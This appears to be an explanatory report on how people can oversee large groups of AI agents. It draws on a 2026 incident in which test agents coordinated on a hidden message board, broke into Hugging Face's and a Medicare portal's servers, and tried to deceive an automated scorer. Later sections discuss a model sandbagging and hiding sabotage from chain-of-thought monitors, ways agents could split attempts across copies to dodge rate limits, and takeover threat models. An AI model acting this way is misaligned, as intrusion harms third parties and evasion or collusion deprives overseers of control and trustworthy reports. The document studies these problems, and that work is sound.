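On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. In the afternoon another agent gained deeper access and became one of the attack's coordinators, assigning others to specialised "lanes". The earlier coordinator played only a minor part and lost interest when the attack did not find what it was looking for. The group therefore changed both its main activity and its leaders within a day, which few human organisations of a thousand people could do.

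Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another continued but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the proposer obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had found the login details, so it objected to deceiving a user even though it had taken part in breaking into the company's servers.

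The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, but none in which it did. A company of about 1,200 people that behaved like this would probably have had at least one whistleblower. A few of these agents saw no way to reach a person, though they didn't look for one. A simple reporting channel might therefore have helped.

### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply.

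The loss of the coordinators could explain the drop, but so could the loss of a large share of the group's ordinary members at the same time, or the fact that the attack had produced little that helped with the test. The remaining agents could still work together, since by 13 July they had returned to OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator access to one of them. After that date, a new set of agents found the board and also began signing messages. Knowledge stored in a shared place can outlast the agents that put it there, so stopping those agents may not prevent others from continuing their work.

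OpenAI had encountered part of the problem before the attack. In late June, agents were leaving one another messages on an internal system. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which also erased the messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and the first agents in the investigators' data began running that evening. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours later, some were exchanging messages again.

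Most of the agents stopped nearly 21 hours after the first successful intrusion at Hugging Face. If all 700 had taken part throughout, they would have done about 14,700 hours of work, or roughly seven working years for one person. The true total is lower because many agents joined late, but each agent may have worked much faster than a person. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI collected the contents of the board on 20 July, and Wijk and colleagues published their account on 26 August, 44 days after the lockout.

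## How much of the work people can check

Three investigators with six days at OpenAI could not read everything the agents had written, and the overseers of any large group of agents will have the same trouble. Suppose that *a* items of work arrive every hour, and that each of *c* reviewers can properly check *r* items an hour. A backlog grows whenever

*a* > *c* × *r*

If agents produce 100 reports an hour and ten reviewers each check six an hour, the backlog grows by 40 reports an hour. After a 40-hour week, the reviewers are 1,600 reports behind and would need nearly 27 hours to catch up, even if the agents stopped.

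Delays begin before reviewers reach this limit, because work arrives irregularly and some items take longer to check than others. In the simplest model of a queue, if a reviewer can check an average of ten items an hour and an average of *a* items arrive each hour, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(10 − *a*) hours. This is 12 minutes if an average of five items arrive each hour, one hour if nine arrive, and ten hours if 9.9 arrive. Overseers who have to stop a harmful action in time therefore need spare capacity.

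The word "properly" matters too, since reviewers can always get through more work by reading it less carefully.

### Reading the agents' messages

The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 is a useful test of the formula. About 70,000 messages and files appeared in five days, or about 580 an hour. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours. Ten people reading at once, day and night, could have kept up on average, but they would have fallen behind on 11 July, when traffic peaked. Staffing this in eight-hour shifts would take thirty people, which OpenAI could easily have afforded.

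Finding the messages would have been harder. Wijk and colleagues report that the part of the system where agents left them contained about 20 million files and directories, nearly 300 for every message or file on the board. Looking at each for one second would take a person more than 5,500 hours. The agents began their messages with the same two letters, so anyone who knew this could pick them out at once, but they would first have had to suspect that the board existed.

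The messages were also hard to understand. Many were strings of abbreviations and invented names, and the investigators could seldom interpret them without a lot of context. At first they thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the board's main coordinator. One minute per message is probably too low an estimate for a reader who has to work out details like this.

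People could have read all the messages, but not all the transcripts that contained much of their context. There were about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, they contained about 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 working years to read.

OpenAI also had some idea where to look. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation still went ahead. More people checking the work would have made little difference if nobody acted on what they found.

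### A company that doubled its output

Software companies already have to check large amounts of AI work every day. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. Colleagues normally review a pull request before it is merged into the product.

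The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers each averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so they hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI use. They are more confident of the direction than of the size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

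Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company changed its review process.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
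| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but much more slowly than the total.

Most of this increase seems to have come from having more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the figures can't show how many were superficial.

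Two measures gave no sign that code quality had fallen sharply. The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security flaws, code that will be hard to maintain, and faults that nobody has noticed yet, which are more likely in code that nobody has read.

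### Whether checking was the bottleneck

Review slowed the company's work. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Among pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth took more than 114 hours from start to finish at the worst point and still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

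The company's output doubled anyway because it sent more changes through AI review and automatic approval. An organisation that can't check everything may decide to check less, so a shortage of human reviewers doesn't necessarily limit the agents' output.

In software more generally, much of the gain disappears before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The total increase rose to 140% with the addition of interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents, but releases of finished software increased far less.

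Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. Consider a standard economic model with this elasticity, in which the two count equally at first. If human effort stays the same, tripling AI effort raises output by about 24%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%.

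Besides reviewing code, people decide what to build, test it with customers and choose when to release it. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not, and faster checking wouldn't give people more time to use apps. Checking was clearly a bottleneck at the company He and colleagues studied, but the larger study is better evidence that human work in general holds back output.

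### Papers and AI research

Scientific journals and conferences can't easily skip review, because much of their purpose is to decide which work deserves publication. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle. AI may also make each manuscript take longer to judge, because reviewers used to treat clear and thorough writing as a sign of careful work, and now nearly every manuscript can look that way.

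Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. In the long run, Kostakos expects AI systems to both write and review papers.

Human oversight of AI research may shrink too. In July 2025, researchers met to discuss what would happen if AI automated AI development. Their report, *When AI Builds AI*, came from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Jack Clark, in *Into the mist*, an issue of his newsletter, quotes its prediction that "human oversight over AI R&D processes would likely decline" as AI does more of the work. The report adds that faster progress would make it harder for researchers, executives, policymakers and the public to notice problems, understand them and intervene.

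The first prediction fits what happened at the software company, where people reviewed a smaller share of the work as AI wrote more of it. AI research could follow the same pattern, especially since much of it is writing and testing code. The timing is far less certain, because experts disagree widely about how quickly AI could speed up its own development.

### AI reviewers

The main reply is that AI can do the checking. If a developer runs one AI reviewer for every AI worker, the number of reviewers grows with the amount of work, and the reviewers read as fast as the workers write, so no backlog needs to form. The extra computing power may be expensive but need not be prohibitively so. If checking a piece of work takes a quarter as much computation as producing it, the developer needs 25% more computing power.

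According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company already monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools for signs that the model is acting against its users' or developer's intentions. It says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

AI reviewers can find real errors. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials of a Google tool at two conferences, STOC and ICML, in which 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful. Among participants with theory papers, 35.4% said the tool had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures don't measure how many errors the tool missed.

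In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), forty-five scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers made some criticisms that the human reviewers hadn't, and 81.8% of these were correct, so an AI reviewer could add a good deal to a human panel.

Replacing the whole panel with AI reviewers worked less well. Three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had commented on, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human would. Similar reviewers may agree because they are right, but they are also more likely to make correlated errors, such as overlooking the same problem.

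Shared blind spots matter even more when the reviewer has to catch dangerous behaviour, because a second reviewer doesn't help if it misses the same actions as the first. Developers could use models from different companies or with different training, but these may also share many blind spots.

### Who checks the checkers

People also have to check an AI reviewer's reports. Suppose agents complete a million runs, 100 of which contain something dangerous. The reviewer catches 90 of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless runs. It sends people about 10,090 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred are real. At half an hour each, the alerts take about 5,000 hours to investigate. People now have to check only about 1% of the runs, but they will be tempted to dismiss alerts after the first few hundred false ones.

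Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a problem may be easy to detect in a single run by monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this doesn't mean a company can raise useful alarms across millions of runs. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched millions of past runs and found earlier cases of agents communicating without permission. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that hindsight had by then made the company's searches better at finding such behaviour. AI can evidently read at this scale, but knowing what to look for helps a great deal.

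Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with their AI analysts, which wrote well over a thousand pages about the attack. The pages were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The analysts also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to take much of the rest on trust. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but no human team could have done the work in the time available.

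They also couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied, particularly because the transcripts might have encouraged the analysts to side with other agents. They noticed no case of this but weren't confident that they would have. Clark expects people to need AI "translation agents" to follow what other AI systems say to one another, and he also sees a danger that the translators might come to side with those systems.

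Agents may also try to deceive an AI reviewer. The agents in July worked hard to deceive the automated scorer that they thought would read their transcripts, but the investigators found no case where the agents' stated aim was to deceive people. If AI systems do most of the checking, agents trying to pass will have good reason to learn to fool them.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Much of the hope for AI reviewers depends on their being able to read an agent's chain of thought. If an agent plans in readable words, a weaker or cheaper model may be able to recognise a bad plan even if it couldn't have done the work itself. The agents in July were often very open about what they were doing.

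OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra has more control over what appears there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes hide sabotage from them. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which refers to a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored.

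These results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

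The lower number of flags is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model would receive fewer flags if it behaved better or if it were better at hiding what it does. OpenAI has other evidence of good behaviour, but the example shows why people can't judge an AI reviewer only by how few flags it raises. They can test the reviewer by planting known violations among ordinary work and counting how many it finds, though this shows only how well it finds violations like the ones somebody thought to plant.

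### Checking less or slowing down

Random sampling can find common problems without people checking everything, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in July, about 4% of them joined the board, and a random sample of 100 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of those. If only one agent had misbehaved, the chance of the sample including it would have been about one in 300. Reviewers would also have to recognise the problem, and they couldn't read each sampled transcript in full, because a transcript of two million tokens would take a person about 100 hours to read.

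Outside reviewers may also have to choose which period to review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Reviewers can learn a lot about how a company works in four weeks, but new models and new tests can change the risks soon afterwards, as they did at OpenAI by July.

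Reviewers can improve on random sampling by focusing on work that is more likely to go wrong. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Reviewers who checked only the agents assigned to them would have covered less than a quarter of the tasks and still seen most of the trouble. OpenAI worked this out afterwards, but the test's designers had already warned that some of the tasks might be impossible.

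Another way to save effort is to review only consequential actions. OpenAI offers a mode for its coding agents in which a second model checks any action that needs special permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. In early experiments on runs from the July attack, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A few flags per run might have been enough, because people could have stopped the agents after the first one. However, OpenAI ran the experiments itself and already knew which runs had gone wrong.

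The method also depends on knowing which actions are consequential. The agents could post on the board with the same minimal permissions they used to install software, so a reviewer that checked only actions requiring special permissions would probably have missed the start of the collaboration. It might still have caught the attack that followed.

People can also ask for work in a form that is easier to check, as mathematicians do with Lean proofs. Tests can partly do this for software, but few other kinds of work have checks as reliable.

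The most direct solution is to limit how fast the agents work. If ten reviewers can each properly check six items an hour, overseers would cap the agents at 60 items an hour, or somewhat fewer to avoid long delays. They could also limit how long each agent runs. OpenAI found that the longer its agents had to work, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their environment and join the board, so shorter runs might prevent some problems as well as leaving less to read.

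Limiting agents to the pace of their reviewers would give up much of the speed that makes large groups of agents attractive. In He and colleagues' study, the company instead set a target for more output and put no cap on spending on AI tools. A developer that adopts the limit may also fall behind competitors that don't, so it has a reason to want the limit applied to everyone.

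## How fast laboratories and governments act together

Rival companies would have to agree on such a limit for it to apply to everyone, and governments would probably have to enforce it. Events in the second half of 2026 give some idea of how long this takes, both when people respond to a single incident and when they try to slow AI development as a whole.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved researching public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then turned to a statistics website belonging to another, Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It found it could send commands to the server through the public page without logging in, and used this to read some internal files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*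 puts the break-in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

The breach seems to have done little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the government has since released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, so outsiders can see how the time was spent.

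| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email waits in an inbox | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the website offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

Detection took longest. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's systems missed the intrusion and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI found the intrusion only in a review of past runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have found it slightly earlier.

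Working out who was responsible took hardly any time because OpenAI found the breach in its own records. If Australia had noticed an intruder first, it would have had to trace the traffic to a company and then ask that company which of its many agents had sent it.

OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the company also chose to wait until it could give a full account. It later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The notice it finally sent was a five-paragraph email, and Services Australia took four days to confirm the flaw. A similar email in August would probably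 have been enough to get the website closed.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. A weekend then slowed the response. On 15 September security staff confirmed the flaw, told Australia's digital intelligence agency at 5.26 p.m. and took the website offline at 6 p.m. They didn't have to wait for the country's leaders, as the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

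An instant response from Services Australia would have saved less than six of the 88 days. As with SARS, most of the delay came before the people who could respond knew about the problem.

A deadline for notification would have helped more. According to news coverage that a government employee quoted in one of the released emails, OpenAI said in September that it would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August was 28 August, nearly two weeks before Australia received the email. A deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone noticed.

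### Pauses, a letter and an accord

Slowing AI development involves many more decisions than closing a website. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". War on the Rocks, a security and defence website, summarises its aim as developing new capabilities slowly enough for safety research, evaluation and governance to keep up.

Companies first acted separately. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* explains. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said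 it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

A company can stop its own work within days because it needs nobody else's consent. For the same reason, it can start again whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough.

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of development, and countries would cooperate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators.

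Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page agreement with four layers of controls and audits. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, an internal team checks that this works, and an outside auditor and a board committee provide further scrutiny. None of these layers limits how fast companies develop AI, so the accord doesn't provide the industry coordination that Amodei wanted.

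The companies were probably able to agree quickly because the accord was short, voluntary and vague about dates. They settled some of the dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have their board committees meet by the same date.

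The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing. In that time, 1,000 copies of an AI system working at ten times human speed could do about 22 million hours of human work, or roughly 11,000 working years for one person. Most of that work might be harmless, but all of it could happen while companies were still setting up their controls.

International coordination has gone less far. On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A reporting channel would not help either government detect an incident, but it could shorten delays like the 29 days before Australia heard from OpenAI, provided the governments agree in advance what they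 must report and someone is always available to receive reports.

War on the Rocks warns that such pledges may become "performative restraint", in which companies announce safeguards but still decide for themselves what pace is acceptable. It notes that thousands of people signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause, and that three years later the technology had advanced considerably. It accepts that voluntary disclosure has some value, since OpenAI itself revealed much of what outsiders know about the July attack.

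### Evaluators inside the companies

By December, companies had made the most progress on the first of Amodei's steps. Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, would get more work if companies embedded evaluators, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

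Anthropic began to give METR this kind of access within 33 days of Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

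Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

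OpenAI took 65 days, signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company and whether its safeguards would detect such attempts. Apollo can publish what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

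Critics also object that the evaluators can't talk freely to staff. Employees who haven't received prior approval can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, adds that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This matters because employees often know about a problem before it appears in any report. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator.

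In the Medicare case, embedded evaluators could have pressed OpenAI to warn Australia at once if they had seen the security team's record on 12 August. They would have been less useful in June, unless they happened to look at the right run out of billions. They also have no power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

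### Why rivals and governments find it hard to agree

No company wants to slow down alone, so companies can sincerely support pacing and still keep going. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a worrying model without negotiating with anyone, but this offers no protection against a less careful company. Zuckerberg did sign the accord, and he said at the White House that people need to be able to trust AI to do what its makers want, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

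Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic withholds its models' design from METR partly because the same evaluators may work for its competitors. But evaluators may need to know such secrets to judge a risk. Governments can be secretive too. While Services Australia was investigating the breach, its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to announce anything without mutual agreement.

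Competition law also makes it harder for laboratories to act together. Laws such as the US Sherman Act prohibit competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a pact to delay new products could look like a cartel. A safety motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies can share safety research or adopt the same tests with much less legal risk, but they would probably want a law or explicit government permission before jointly limiting training.

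The current US government is unlikely to ask for such a limit. Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 4 October he created a task force to help keep America in the lead. The case for his position is that a slowdown by American companies alone could let China overtake them without making the world any safer. This is a strong argument against a pause by one country, but much weaker against a pause that both countries could verify.

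Other governments and officials are acting separately. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Together, these efforts may put effective pressure on companies, but a company can't easily plan around them, and none would stop a dangerous agent within hours.

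### Christiano's case that people may act too late

Paul Christiano doubts that governments have much time left to improve. He helped to invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks only for himself. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. In the version he published with Wiblin, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would control events and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the risk at something like a coin flip. He stresses that no model or comparable past event supports a precise number.

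His second lecture comes close to the organisational argument. Judging by progress since 2018, he says, the world could within four years have billions of AI systems that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at everything. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists things such systems might do, including attacking computers, manipulating people, creating new weapons and taking over robots. An army or government can usually concentrate on only a few emergencies at a time. Billions of coordinated systems could create many at once, in different countries, before officials knew that the emergencies were connected.

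Christiano thinks that shutting down such systems would be harder than it sounds. People may not notice the danger in time, because AI development is becoming "extremely hard" for them to follow and they will have to rely on AI to check other AI. Any company or country that stopped would also risk falling behind rivals that continued. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his worry that even a powerful system withheld for safety reasons could leak or be stolen, because AI companies' security is too weak. Christiano therefore wants developers to slow down now, while they build the security and institutions they would need to stop later.

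In his view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, and mainly lacked agents treating people as obstacles and seeking complete control. These are large differences. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face locked them out, so the attack is weak evidence about whether agents could defeat a government that was fighting back. The attack and the Medicare breach are much better evidence for his claim that people may notice too late. His timing also depends on AI research speeding up as mathematics did in October, though he accepts that AI research is messier and depends more on scarce computing power.

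If human institutions are too slow, people could let AI systems make more of the decisions, but Amodei rejects this as a way to govern. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says societies should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He is more open to AI doing particular jobs, but suggests limits on using it to build new AI, which may otherwise improve faster than people can control.

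### A pause that worked in seconds

People can also decide in advance when to stop, as some financial exchanges do. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by US market regulators, describes a crash that trading programs helped to cause. At 2.32 that afternoon, a large fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

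The price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software detected that further sales could cause a steep fall and automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The regulators published their full explanation on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. If the exchange had needed to understand the cause before acting, the pause would have come too late.

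But the pause covered only one market. Many individual shares continued to fall, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. The following month, regulators introduced a five-minute trading pause on every US exchange for many large companies' shares. An AI developer's limits have a similar weakness to the single-market pause if its competitors don't adopt them.

AI developers could set comparable limits. The Australian website had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way in. A developer could automatically halt any agent that keeps trying to enter a system after a refusal, and notify the system's owner. If that rule had worked in June, it might have cut the detection time from 54 days to seconds. Harmless agents also meet refusals all the time, so the developer would have to choose the threshold carefully, as an exchange does with prices.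 People could debate most of that choice beforehand, at human speed.

The comparison fails where agents have a reason to avoid the limit. A falling market can't plan to avoid a trading pause, and the traders in 2010 could not switch off the exchange's software. OpenAI's agents spent days in July trying to get past a check that they only believed existed. Agents that knew the rule about refusals could divide the attempts among many copies so that no copy reached the threshold, or could attack the counting software. That software would have to run where agents can't reach it, and developers would have to test it with agents that are trying to beat it. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades afterwards, but if an agent's action can't be undone, the limit has to stop the agent before it acts.
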